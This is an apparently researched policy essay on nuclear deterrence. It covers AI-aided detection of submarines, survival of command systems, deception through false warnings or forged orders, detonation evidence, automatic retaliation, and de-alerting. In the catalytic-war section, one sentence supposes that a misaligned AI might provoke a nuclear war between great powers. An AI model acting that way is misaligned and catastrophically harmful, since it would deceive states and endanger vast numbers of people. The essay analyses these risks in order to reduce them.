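In the best-known warning, a 2017 article in *International Security*, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that accurate weapons had made hardening less useful and that better sensors were doing the same to concealment. *Transparent Oceans?*, a later paper from the ANU National Security College, examined the argument that future sensors could leave submarines unable to hide.

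Pimpale extends the argument to AI, suggesting that a country with a large lead could use AI to cut the cost of equipment that is already possible but too expensive, such as huge networks of radar satellites. It might be able to carry out a disarming strike two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead. If the strike came as a surprise, the attacker would only have to find a few submarines, because everything else would be at a known location. It would also need defences against any weapons it missed, perhaps including 100,000 interceptors in orbit. Pimpale again ties the danger to the size of the lead in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026).

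This argument is about what might be technically feasible, and it depends on many things working together the first time. Pimpale expected AI to automate much software work by the mid-2030s, and progress has been faster than that. But Pimpale acknowledges that physical experiments would eventually limit the pace of research, and a rival would have a good chance of noticing 100,000 new satellites even if their owner disguised them.

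Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani disagreed in Foreign Affairs in 2025, and explained their case in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast about AI risk. They accept that AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar, but they expect the defender to respond. It could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines underwater as decoys. It could also cover roads with netting or build dummy trucks to hide its mobile launchers. An attacker also could not test its methods by rehearsing a strike on a whole arsenal.

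They are less reassuring about launchers than about submarines. AI is already good at tasks like recognising trucks in large numbers of satellite images, and public parades have supplied pictures to train it on. It could greatly reduce the area an attacker would need to bombard. Winter-Levy also allows that one side could be ahead for a time, as the United States was in the Cold War.

Other research mostly suggests that submarines will remain hard to find. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. Only AI that processes sound from passive sonar, which listens without sending out pulses, could improve detection, and the gains were gradual. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick reaches a similar judgement for the next 20 years, partly because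 new sensors are easier to install and maintain near home, where they protect a country's own boats, than in distant oceans. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming is shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it studied, which may also help submarines stay hidden.

Asia Times reports that an academic named Stupples predicts the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s. Edward Geist, by contrast, expects AI to help the side that is hiding. He thinks AI may act as a "fog of war machine" and so preserve deterrence, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

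The sceptics have the better evidence about known technology. Their forecasts for later decades deserve less confidence, because nobody can yet assess detection methods that AI might make possible. For now, a state can reasonably rely on submarines in the open ocean to survive an attack, but relying on mobile launchers is riskier.

### Would anyone be able to give the order?

Weapons that survive an attack deter only if they can still receive a valid order. An attacker would have to destroy ten submarines separately, but all ten wait for orders from the same small group of people. If there is a 10 per cent chance that no valid order can get out, there is a 10 per cent chance that none of the 900 warheads would be launched, and building more submarines would not reduce that chance.

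Refusing to launch on warning makes this problem more serious, because the command system must then work after the attack, when the president may be dead, rather than for just the few more minutes that an early launch requires.

A state that waits therefore needs successors who are elsewhere, know they are in charge, and can prove it to the forces. In Russia, only three people are believed to have the briefcases used to authorise a launch: Vladimir Putin, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. Kristensen and colleagues report that an order from Putin also needs the signature of one of the other two. This guards against a rash decision by one leader, but an attack that killed the other two could block a valid order even if Putin survived.

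Command posts survive in much the same ways as weapons. Some bunkers are 700 metres underground, which Lalwani says is deep enough to withstand a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. But a deep bunker needs working antennas on the surface, so the people inside could survive and still be unable to reach anyone. Airborne posts keep moving, and the curve of the Earth limits how far away radar can detect them, while mobile posts on land are easier for AI to track.

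Submarines are the hardest forces to contact because ordinary radio does not penetrate far into the sea. Very low frequencies go a little deeper, but they require either enormous transmitters on shore, which are easy targets, or aircraft that trail long antennas. States also have backups. Sirena-M missiles at a Russian regiment in Yurya carry no warheads and are believed to transmit launch codes instead. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister may have told the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed. Russia's Perimeter system serves a similar purpose, though automatic retaliation has its own dangers.

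Having several routes for sending orders gives less protection if they can fail together. Suppose there are three routes, each with a 30 per cent chance of failing in an attack. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is 2.7 per cent. If a part they all depend on, such as the system that proves an order is genuine, also has a 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance of losing all three rises to about 12 per cent.

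Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most likely way for AI to cause such a shared failure. Intruders might block orders long enough for the attacker to hunt down more of the surviving forces. But the networks that carry those orders are among the best defended that any state has, and an attacker could not test its software on the real target without risking discovery.

Long submarine patrols give the defender time to restore command after an attack. American patrols last 77 days on average, and one lasted 140. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to keep the submarines cut off for weeks while survivors looked for a successor to give the launch order and a transmitter to send it. How well any country's survivors could do this is secret, so the case for waiting is weaker on command than on weapons.

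### False evidence that the forces are exposed

Leaders will wait only while they believe that their forces would survive, and a deceiver can undermine that belief without finding any submarines. A false intelligence report, with convincing maps, might claim that a rival is following every missile submarine, or a series of faults might suggest that someone has cut the links to the fleet. Leaders who had ruled out launching on warning might then return to it to avoid losing the missiles in their silos. A false report of an attack, which would have been fairly harmless under their earlier policy, could then start a war.

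The danger is hypothetical, but exaggerated claims about submarines already circulate. Asia Times describes Chinese articles, possibly published with state approval, which say that a new detection system could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research organisation, replied that this would take many layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on the sounds of individual boats. If American leaders believed the 5 per cent figure, they would expect an average of about 45 of the 900 warheads on ten submarines at sea to survive, and would see about a 60 per cent chance of losing all ten submarines.

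*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the risks countries will take with AI in nuclear matters depend on beliefs about technological progress as well as the progress itself. The Institute for Law & AI expects countries to adopt high-risk strategies if very advanced AI threatens their ability to retaliate. They might do the same if they only believed it did. A country could also overestimate its ability to destroy an enemy's weapons. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons. If the report were wrong, a president who believed it might be tempted to strike first.

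If no warheads arrive within about half an hour, leaders know that a warning of attack was false. False evidence of vulnerability could worry a government for years, because nothing would disprove it by a set time. But leaders also have far longer to check it, and they can choose checks that whoever planted the evidence does not control.

A navy could check a claim that a rival is tracking its submarines by comparing the claimed positions with the real ones. If they matched, the rival might be tracking the boats or might have stolen the patrol plan. To find out which, the navy could tell its captains to choose new courses at random and report them to nobody. If later intelligence still gave the right positions, the rival probably could track the boats. If the positions followed the old plan, the leak was on shore and the navy could fix it.

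Delousing, in which a navy searches behind its own submarines for pursuers, offers a second check. Suppose leaders think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a rival is trailing the whole fleet. They then receive a report that would be certain to appear if this were true, and would have a 1 in 100 chance of appearing through forgery or error if it were not. The odds that the fleet is being trailed rise to about 1 to 10. The navy searches behind five submarines, with an 80 per cent chance each time of exposing any pursuer, and finds none. If all five were being trailed, the chance of missing every pursuer would be 0.2 to the fifth power, or 1 in 3,125, so the odds fall to about 1 to 31,000. The searches would not detect tracking from space, and the result would be worthless if the deceiver also controlled the sensors.

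Communications with submarines are hard to test because a submarine that answers a message may reveal its position. Crews returning from patrol can compare the messages they received with those that headquarters sent, using paper records if they distrust the network. American submarines make 30 to 36 patrols a year, so this check could happen every 10 to 12 days on average. It would expose a long-standing fault but not a very recent one.

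If leaders still doubt that enough weapons would survive, they can send more submarines to sea or disperse other forces without returning to launch on warning. That would leave more weapons to retaliate with and keep the protection against false alarms. However, a rival might mistake the sudden departures for preparations to attack, and enemy submarines could be waiting outside the ports to hunt the departing boats. A navy would do better to check those waters first and send the boats out a few at a time.

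## What can still be falsified after a state has decided to wait?

A state that retaliates only after a nuclear explosion still depends on reports to learn that the explosion happened and who caused it, and its crews must know that an order to respond is genuine. Faking the explosion is nearly impossible without a nuclear weapon, so a deceiver would do better to falsify the evidence of who was responsible or interfere with the orders.

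### What a nuclear explosion leaves behind

A missile track shows that something is flying, but not what it carries. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* points out that a strike becomes unambiguously nuclear only at the end of the track. Only a few satellites and radars record the track, whereas an explosion leaves several kinds of physical trace that organisations in many countries record.

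The earliest trace of a nuclear explosion is a double flash of light, which occurs because the fireball's own shock wave briefly hides it. The time from the start of the flash to the dip between the two peaks helps estimate the size of the bomb, according to Space Academy, an educational website. The explosion also gives off an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that is almost identical to the pulse from lightning when recorded more than about 1,000 kilometres away. If the explosion is in space or the upper atmosphere, the easiest signs to detect are X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons.

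American sensors for all of these are on the roughly 30 GPS navigation satellites and on some satellites in higher orbits. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Cosmic custodians* (2022) explains that ground computers search the data for the right signals in the right proportions, and that human operators report a detected explosion to the White House. In July 2026 the Space Force received the fifth sensor package of the newest type, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA delivers new nuclear detonation sensors to Space Force* (2026). The packages detect only explosions above ground, which is enough to recognise an attack.

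A separate, international network detects the waves that an explosion sends through rock, air and water. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), a Vienna-based body preparing to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, runs it with stations in dozens of countries. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 certified stations of a planned 321. Seismometers and microphones can locate an explosion and estimate its size, but they cannot show that it was nuclear. Only radioactive debris can do that reliably, as CTBTO's *Radionuclide data processing and analysis* explains.

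The times for seismic and pressure waves in the table are rough calculations from their usual speeds.

| Trace | Who records it | How soon | What could be mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double flash | US satellites | Seconds | A fault or an impact on the satellite |
| Electromagnetic pulse | US satellites | Seconds | Distant lightning |
| X-rays, gamma rays, neutrons | US satellites, for explosions at high altitude | Seconds | A sensor fault |
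| Seismic waves | 155 certified CTBTO stations, national networks | About 8 min over 5,000 km | An earthquake or large chemical explosion |
| Pressure waves in air | 54 certified CTBTO stations | Nearly an hour over 1,000 km | A meteor, volcano or large chemical explosion |
| Visible destruction | Survivors, rescuers, aircraft | Minutes to hours | A large chemical explosion |
| Radioactive debris | Local teams, aircraft, 73 certified CTBTO stations | Hours at the scene, days or weeks far away | A reactor accident, until analysts compare the materials |

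Debris provides slow evidence because the wind has to carry it to a distant station. The station then collects particles for 24 hours, lets them cool for 24 and measures them for 24 (Moring 2021, *The CTBT IMS radionuclide network*). The network's designers wanted at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting a one-kiloton explosion within about 14 days (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues 2012, *CTBTO*). Analysis at a specialised laboratory can take another seven days. A country that had been hit would know sooner that the explosion was nuclear, since its own teams could measure radiation at the edge of the damage within hours.

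### Forging the report is easier than forging the traces

An intruder might need to alter only the output of one processing centre to fake a report of a nuclear explosion. According to Hayes, the American system processes these reports separately from missile warnings, so someone who had falsified a missile warning would have to break into a second system. The separation is incomplete, because older missile-warning satellites also carried detonation sensors and both kinds of report go to the same command posts.

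To fake all the traces, a forger would have to corrupt the satellites, the seismic stations of many countries and the telephone calls of people in the supposedly destroyed city. The satellite data alone would be hard to get right. *Cosmic custodians* and *Space-based nuclear detonation detection mission endures*, a press release about the sensors, both describe how the system works out where and when a bomb went off, partly from time-stamped signals. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so satellites at different distances record the same flash at slightly different moments, and forged signals would need matching differences. CTBTO stations sign their data digitally with a key held in tamper-resistant equipment, and Coyne and colleagues add that many stations also report whether someone has opened the vault.

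A large chemical explosion would produce genuine seismic waves, pressure waves and damage. After ammonium nitrate exploded in the port of Beirut in August 2020, some people online mistook the mushroom-shaped cloud for a nuclear attack. But the explosion left no radioactive debris, so anyone with a radiation meter could have corrected the mistake.

The protection these traces give depends on when a state acts. Under the rule described earlier, a state launches its silo-based missiles as soon as detectors report an explosion at the predicted time, so it can use only the traces from the first few seconds. Those come from one family of satellites and one chain of computers. Waiting ten more minutes would add seismic records from abroad and calls from the scene. More warheads might destroy more silos during the wait, but that matters little to a state with submarines safely at sea.

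An event recorded by only one kind of evidence can remain in dispute for decades. On 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash near the Prince Edward Islands, between South Africa and Antarctica. A White House panel of scientists concluded that it was probably not a nuclear explosion and suggested that a tiny meteoroid had struck the satellite. Many specialists now believe that Israel tested a nuclear weapon there with South African help, though Israel has never confirmed this.

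Requiring detonation sensors to agree makes the system more likely to miss a real explosion. If each of three sensors independently detects 90 per cent of explosions, at least one will detect an explosion 99.9 per cent of the time, but all three will do so only 73 per cent of the time. War on the Rocks reports that insiders call this "the silent sensor syndrome". The article treats a hidden attack as a greater concern than a false one. It describes how an enemy might persuade operators that a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere was a meteorite, or cause so many false alarms beforehand that operators hesitate to declare a real emergency.

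The article proposes that the satellite data no longer be classified. If anyone could receive them, an intruder in one military centre could no longer control what everybody knew. India and Pakistan, for example, could confirm that a power cut had come from a solar storm and not from the pulse of a nuclear weapon. A country at war with the United States could also use the data to assess the damage it had suffered. The article counts this as a benefit because that country might then stop fighting.

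### What an explosion does not settle

Even when everyone agrees that a nuclear weapon has exploded, its origin may be unknown. It could have arrived on a missile, a ship or a truck. The government that owned it may have ordered the attack, lost control of a commander or had the weapon stolen. One explosion also doesn't show whether others will follow. The American instruction on nuclear detonations requires officers to assess each explosion separately, even if they have already judged earlier ones to be part of an attack.

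Nuclear forensics is the work of identifying who made a bomb from its remains. Analysts study the debris for signs of the bomb's fuel and design, then compare these with what they know about each country's weapons. *Post detonation nuclear forensics* calls the task "singularly difficult technically" and the political decisions that follow it "daunting". In 2010 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, found that the work took longer than desired, even though exercises had given the laboratories advance notice and fairly good data. Their 2021 report, *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence*, found that the timeline had since improved but also described recent organisational setbacks.

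In an early success for nuclear forensics, an American weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska in 1949 picked up debris from the first Soviet nuclear test a few days after the explosion. President Truman announced the test several weeks later, according to The National Interest's *The Evolving Missions of Technical Nuclear Forensics*. Attribution was easy then because only one country other than the United States was a plausible suspect. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and debris traced to one country's stock would not show who had used the weapon.

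Strategists of the 1950s and 1960s, including Herman Kahn, worried about catalytic war, in which a third party provokes two others into fighting. The third party might be a state that wanted two rivals destroyed, or a terrorist group. The usual objection is that a nuclear war between large powers would endanger the culprit too, and that discovery would be disastrous for it. Both are good reasons to think few governments would try. These risks would deter a group with no territory much less, and might not deter a misaligned AI, though an AI would still need someone else's nuclear weapon.

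### One real bomb and ten false missiles

Suppose that countries A and B are in a crisis. A's satellite and radar data falsely show ten missiles coming from B, and A intercepts a forged message that appears to be B's order to attack. At the minute the first missile should arrive, a real nuclear bomb planted by a third party explodes at one of A's naval bases.

The table assumes that A's submarines survive and that A's other sensors are working normally.

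| A's rule for retaliation | What happens |
|---|---|
| Launch on warning | A attacks B before the bomb explodes |
| Launch at once if an explosion occurs at the predicted time | A attacks B, because the explosion is real and on time |
| Carry out a delayed order unless the president cancels it | A attacks B if the explosion seems to confirm the warning, or if the president cannot be reached |
| Launch only if the explosions match the predicted attack | A waits, because nine explosions are missing |
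| Launch only on a new order, given after an investigation | A has time to find out who was responsible |

The missing explosions are strong evidence that the warning was false. If ten real warheads were arriving, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of exploding, the chance of one explosion or none would be about 1 in 240,000. But a careful deceiver would forge a single missile so that the number of explosions matched, and a rule based only on whether the numbers match would fail.

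A single missile cannot disarm A, which gives A a different reason to wait. A would still have nearly all its forces the next day, so it would lose little by investigating. Officers could look for radars with their own lines to the command post, and engineers could examine whether the bomb had gone off on the ground or in the air. B could open its launch sites and offer comparison samples. None of this would be conclusive alone, and A would also need to check the forged message. A country whose submarines can stay at sea for weeks could take that long to answer.

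Public anger might keep a government from waiting weeks. A government that had lost a naval base would face demands for immediate revenge against the obvious suspect, and the catalytic plan depends on those demands. Waiting for a new order gives leaders time to resist them, but leaders may still give in.

### Forged and blocked orders

A deceiver who cannot fool the leaders might try to bypass them by forging a launch order. The main defence against this is authentication codes. An American president proves his identity to the Pentagon with a code from a card, and the order then goes to the crews as a short coded message. Two crew members compare part of the message with codes kept in a locked safe and must agree that it is valid. Since the late 1990s, American submarine crews have also needed a combination, sent from outside the submarine, to open a safe containing a launch key. An intruder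 who could send messages but lacked the codes would therefore be unable to cause a launch.

Codes do not help if someone steals them. Even if nobody has, a correct code shows only that the order came from the right person. If a president gave an order because of a false warning, the order would still be valid.

Strict checks also increase the risk that crews will reject a genuine order. Planners want weapons that always fire when properly ordered and never otherwise, but these aims conflict. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* finds the same conflict in the command network. Command centres are few, and they have few links to the forces, mostly one-way. This stops a rogue officer from launching but also means an attacker has fewer centres and links to disable. The article rates these centres as both the hardest and the most dangerous targets for a cyberattack.

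A state that has decided to wait can more easily choose how strictly to check launch orders, because it has time to resend a genuine order that fails. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and the failures are independent, three attempts leave a 0.1 per cent chance that the order never gets through. A crew that obeys a forged order, however, cannot take the missiles back. The state can therefore use very strict checks and treat a missing or doubtful order as an instruction to do nothing until a better one arrives.

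### When nobody answers

That default fails if the leaders are dead and no order will ever come. Silence is weak evidence that they are dead, because a broken receiver or an intruder can also cause silence.

Britain's answer is the letter of last resort. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each missile submarine, and officials destroy them unopened when that prime minister leaves office. No letter has ever been published, but the choices reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the commander and joining an ally's forces. The arrangement works only because British submarines, unlike American ones, can physically fire without a code from outside.

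The government keeps secret how a submarine commander decides that Britain has been destroyed. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one of the checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. An ordinary fault could silence one station, but a deceiver would have to cut the submarine off from every broadcast, including those of other countries, for as long as the commander kept listening. The decision still depends on a few people on one boat, who may be listening through the same damaged aerial, but they have the great advantage of no deadline.

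### Perimeter and the case for automatic retaliation

The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in 2011 that the Perimeter system existed and was on duty. Most of the detail about it comes from former Soviet officers and describes the 1980s. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains that if Perimeter detected an attack and could not reach the top leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official operating it, so a person still made the decision. The common description of Perimeter as a machine that would destroy the United States by itself therefore goes beyond what is reliably known. Outsiders do not know whether a person still makes the decision or what sensors the system uses now.

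There is a serious argument for such a system. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on Perimeter, said it was meant to calm leaders who might otherwise launch on an uncertain warning. If they knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths, they could wait. The system should also discourage an enemy from trying to win by killing the leadership, which is why the analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin want the United States to build one.

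But the safety of waiting then depends on the system's sensors. In the scenario above, suppose A had switched on a system like Perimeter at the start of the crisis, and the real bomb exploded in the capital while an intruder blocked communications. The system would detect a real explosion and a complete loss of communications. If it required explosions in several places, one bomb would not be enough, though forged sensor data might supply the rest. The last safeguard would be the official on duty, who would have the same false data as the machine and no superior to ask. A fully automatic version would have no such official.

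Submarines with sealed instructions offer much of the same reassurance without this weakness, because a crew can wait for weeks and look for other evidence. Automation is most attractive to a state whose submarines are few or easy to find. Even then, it seems not worth the risk if deception is a real possibility, because leaders would switch it on in a crisis, when a deceiver would be most likely to act.

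States may want automation for less defensive reasons. Schwartz and Horowitz gave British members of parliament and the public a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on countries that helped it. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when a computer would carry it out. The crisis was imaginary, but the result suggests why a government might accept the danger of automation.

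### What players did when they thought their orders might not get through

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the largest experiment on how people respond to this kind of doubt, a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Sessions took place at the US Naval War College, at Stanford, and in Norway and Argentina, among other places. Teams of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state whose equally strong neighbour had stirred up a revolt in a disputed region. In a second, more intense scenario, the neighbour had invaded and was considering a nuclear strike.

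The researchers randomly gave each team one of four situations. Some teams learned that the neighbour could break into their NC3 and probably stop them from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown time. Some could do the same to the neighbour, some were in both positions, and a control group was in neither.

| In the second scenario | Teams that used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Could attack the neighbour's NC3, own NC3 safe | 21% |
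| Could attack the neighbour's NC3, own NC3 vulnerable | 11% |
| Own NC3 vulnerable, no means of attack | 0% |
| Neither | 0% |

None of the teams that were only vulnerable struck early, although many theorists had expected vulnerable teams to do so before they lost the ability. These teams were also the least likely to put their nuclear forces on alert in the second scenario, and about half their players said the vulnerability had made them more restrained in using nuclear weapons. Confidence was more dangerous than vulnerability, because players who could attack the neighbour's network tended to trust that ability, even though the briefing described it in the same uncertain terms as the vulnerability. Many combined it with conventional attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces. About 30 per cent of the teams that lacked this ability included it in their plans anyway.

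Worryingly, many vulnerable teams gave launch authority to lower-ranking commanders or turned to automation, so that blocking the leaders' orders would achieve nothing. One team told its commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and planned to tell the neighbour about this rule. Under that rule, an intruder could start a nuclear war before anything had exploded, and a serious fault that looked like an intrusion might do the same.

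The game provides less evidence about false warnings, because the imagined intrusion blocked launches rather than falsifying data. Players faced no live opponent, and only 16 per cent described themselves as having nuclear expertise. A real cabinet might also have standing procedures that players had to invent. But Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the vulnerability more severe than a real one would probably be, and it still did not push teams into striking first. They recommend networks with fewer central hubs and more routes between commanders, which would make an attacker less confident of success and give the defender less reason to hand the decision to a machine.

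## What does taking missiles off alert prevent, and can false data undo it?

If a missile needs hours of physical work before it can fly, leaders cannot launch it in response to a false warning that lasts half an hour. This is the main advantage of de-alerting, and it applies whether the warning comes from a broken circuit or deliberate deception. But leaders can reverse every de-alerting measure. Someone who could keep up a deception for days or weeks might persuade them to make the missiles ready to launch, and a short false warning would then be dangerous again.

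### From seconds to weeks

In the best-known proposal, *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997) described ways to delay the launch of each kind of missile. *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces* (Bailey and Barish, 1998), written for the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, examined many of the same measures and argued that a country could easily undo or hide most of them. The table combines the two accounts, but the sailing time and some of the checks are inferences.

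| Measure | Physical change | Time to reverse | How a rival could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detargeting | Crews take the wartime targets out of the missile's computer | Seconds to minutes | No known way |
| Safety switches locked open | Crews enter each silo and pin open the switch that lets the engines ignite | Hours | Inspectors could look at the pin, but could not rule out a hidden bypass |
| Removed components | Crews take out the guidance battery, or the device that opens the silo lid | Hours or longer | Inspections or electronic seals |
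| Removed warheads | Crews take the warheads off the missiles and store them elsewhere | Weeks for a large force | Satellites could watch the work, and inspectors could look at the missiles |
| Submarines on low alert | Crews leave the launch tubes unprepared | About 18 hours | No known way at sea |
| Submarines out of range | Submarines patrol too far away to hit their targets | Hours to days | Only by learning where the submarines are |

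Some ways of taking missiles off alert work in one country but not another. American crews could remove the guidance systems from their submarine missiles and store them on board, but Russian crews cannot reach their missiles from inside the submarine. Russian experts disliked the idea of removing warheads because Russia had too little space to store them. They considered replacing the missiles' pointed nose cones with flat covers, which would protect the warheads but prevent the missiles from flying. Engineers could disable the launchers of truck-mounted missiles, or alter the garages whose sliding roofs let crews fire from inside.

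A single figure for how long it takes to put missiles back on alert can mislead, because the first missile is ready long before the last. Suppose 50 maintenance teams have to remove the pins from 400 silos, and each silo takes two hours, including the drive. Fifty missiles would be ready after two hours and all 400 after sixteen. For a false warning, what matters is the two hours before any missile can be launched, which is still four times as long as a land-based missile's flight. A government that fears a real attack and wants its whole force back would care more about the sixteen hours.

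Bailey and Barish thought some barriers would fail much sooner than their designers expected. For example, crews could clear a blocked silo lid with explosives instead of waiting for a crane. This is a serious problem for a rival that wants to rely on the barrier, but it matters less for preventing a mistaken launch, because crews would still need time to bring the explosives to hundreds of silos and set them.

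### Why the 1994 agreement changed so little

In 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries. Blair and colleagues welcomed the gesture but thought it had little military significance, because commanders could reload the target coordinates within seconds. Bailey and Barish, who disagreed with them about most things, also thought that nobody could verify the change and that crews could reverse it in minutes or less. The delay would hardly matter to a leader with even five minutes to decide.

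The agreement did not solve the problem of accidental launches, either. A Russian missile launched with no programmed target would automatically switch back to its main wartime target, such as a silo in Montana or a command centre in Washington. Neither country could order a missile to destroy itself in flight. The United States aimed its missiles at the open ocean, which might help if one launched by accident, but not if a president ordered an attack because of a false warning. Both countries also kept their war plans, and Blair and Panofsky (2007) wrote that they still aimed thousands of weapons at each other to satisfy official guidance.

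### What happened in 1991

The stand-down of 1991 went much further. At the end of September, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, President George H. W. Bush ordered American bombers off alert on the advice of General Lee Butler. For decades, many of them had stood ready to take off within minutes. Air Force crews unloaded the bombers' nuclear weapons and put them in storage. Bush also took 450 Minuteman II missiles and the missiles on ten Poseidon submarines off alert. The whole stand-down took only a few days.

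Mikhail Gorbachev responded a week later. He ordered more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines deactivated, promised to keep Soviet bombers at low readiness, and confined the missiles carried on trains to their bases. Neither government waited for a treaty on alert levels or for inspections.

Bailey and Barish argue that much of this was not really de-alerting. The Minuteman II missiles were already due for destruction under START I, an arms-reduction treaty, so nobody needed to be able to restore them. Crews took control panels out of the launch centres, fitted safety switches over a few days, and later removed the warheads and the missiles. The last silo was gone by the end of 1997. The bombers are a better precedent, because the United States kept them in service and could have put them back on alert.

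That distinction limits what anyone can infer from 1991. The two governments showed that they could lower readiness within days, without negotiating, when relations were improving. They did not try to keep their main silo missiles off alert during a confrontation, which would be much harder.

### How many weapons are ready now

In 1997 Blair and colleagues estimated that the United States and Russia could fire more than 5,000 nuclear weapons at each other within half an hour. Wright (2017), in *We've Said It, the Post Says It, Now SciAm Too*, put the number on alert at about 900 on each side. SIPRI estimated that about 2,100 warheads worldwide were on high alert at the start of 2025, nearly all of them American or Russian.

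Neither government publishes a count, but the American figure is fairly easy to check. The submarines on hard alert carry 360 to 450 warheads, and about 400 silo missiles carry one each, for a total of 760 to 850. The Russian figure is less certain because it depends on how many mobile missiles could launch from their garages and how many submarines could fire from port. Russia's land-based missiles carry about 900 warheads, so an estimate of 900 on alert implies that nearly all of those missiles are ready to fire, or that some submarines in port are ready as well.

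### The proposal of 1997

Blair and colleagues wanted the United States to take missiles off alert first, because it had the stronger forces and the more reliable command system. Russia usually had only two of its 26 missile submarines at sea, and its General Staff apparently feared that only tens of its missiles could respond after an American first strike. Russia therefore kept some missiles ready in garages and ports as well as in silos. The plan was meant to reduce that fear by removing the American weapons that most threatened Russian silos and bunkers.

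The president would store the warheads from the 50 ten-warhead MX missiles, along with 400 powerful submarine warheads that would be replaced by smaller ones. Crews would pin open the safety switches on about 500 Minuteman III missiles. Submarines would carry four warheads on each missile instead of eight, stay mostly out of range of Russia, and need at least 24 hours to prepare a launch. Russia would then store or immobilise many of its own missiles, put its submarines on the same 24-hour delay, and disable its truck launchers so that crews would need at least a few hours to restore them.

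Six American submarines would remain hidden at sea with up to 576 warheads (24 missiles on each submarine, four warheads on each missile). Russia would keep between 128 and 400 warheads on two submarines, and another 9 to 18 on trucks in the field. It would also have about 2,700 warheads in some 340 silos. Firing two warheads at each silo would take 680, more than the United States would have at sea, and the American warheads would take a day to get ready. Blair and colleagues thought the two countries could finish most of these changes within a year or two.

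### The case against de-alerting

Bailey and Barish doubted that the danger was large enough to justify taking missiles off alert, and noted that some people saw the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995 as the system working as it should. They considered an accidental launch impossible because firing a nuclear weapon requires many deliberate steps by several people. That is a good argument against fears of a stray launch or a rogue officer, but it doesn't address a launch on false warning, in which every step is deliberate. Podvig points out that a false warning sets off the same sequence of events as a real attack, which makes the mistake hard for a command system to recognise.

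Bailey and Barish's strongest objection is that if one country began to restore its forces in a crisis, the other would fear falling behind and do the same. Both might have practised for speed in advance, at the expense of safety, and neither could know whether the other would stop once its missiles were ready. The side that finished first might be tempted to strike. They also quote Senator Bob Smith, who expected that restoring the missiles would seem so provocative that the United States should treat de-alerting as permanent disarmament. A president might then hesitate too long to restore them, which could also tempt a rival to strike.

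Supporters of de-alerting usually reply that a re-alerting race is dangerous only if the winner can disarm the loser. Under the 1997 plan, neither side could easily do that, because each would have warheads on submarines the other could not find. A race over hours or days also gives leaders more time to talk than they have now, when both sides can launch in minutes. The argument is much weaker for a country with few submarines at sea. If it had only two, a rival might hope to destroy both and then hit the country's silos before their missiles were ready.

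Removing warheads takes longer to reverse than any other de-alerting measure, but it would create another weakness and could leave a country the most exposed to attack. Bailey and Barish expected the warheads to end up in a few storage sites, where an enemy could destroy a large part of the force with very few weapons. An attacker aiming two weapons at each target would need only 20 to strike 400 warheads stored at ten sites, but 800 if the warheads stayed on pinned missiles in separate silos.

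Moving warheads also has more ordinary risks. A warhead is easier to steal or sabotage when it is off its missile, and a crew that rarely practises restoring missiles may make mistakes when it has to hurry. Bailey and Barish add that switching a missile's power off and on could make it less reliable, much as a light bulb tends to fail when it is turned on. Pinned switches avoid the need to transport warheads, but crews still have to practise restoring the missiles.

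Bailey and Barish's objections about verification are hard to answer. An inspector can count the warheads in a store, but the owner might have others. Checking which type of warhead a missile carries could reveal secret designs. To be sure nobody had put a warhead back, inspectors would have to stay at the site, and in a crisis the host would probably see them as enemy agents and restrict their access. Instead of de-alerting, Bailey and Barish recommended more visits between the two militaries and a hotline between their senior commanders. These could help officers recognise a false warning, but the missiles would still be ready to launch if the officers missed it.

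### Would 500 ready warheads be few enough?

By the mid-2000s, many proposals had converged on a compromise in which the United States and Russia would each keep about 500 warheads on alert and the rest in reserve. Some supporters thought neither country could then disarm the other, so neither would need to launch on warning.

Podvig calculated the results of a first strike against the forces of 2005 and against forces of 500 warheads. Fewer Russian and American missiles would survive in the smaller forces, but this mattered less for the United States because most of its surviving warheads would be on submarines. Russia would therefore have at least as much reason to launch on warning as before, and a false warning could still lead to the launch of 500 warheads.

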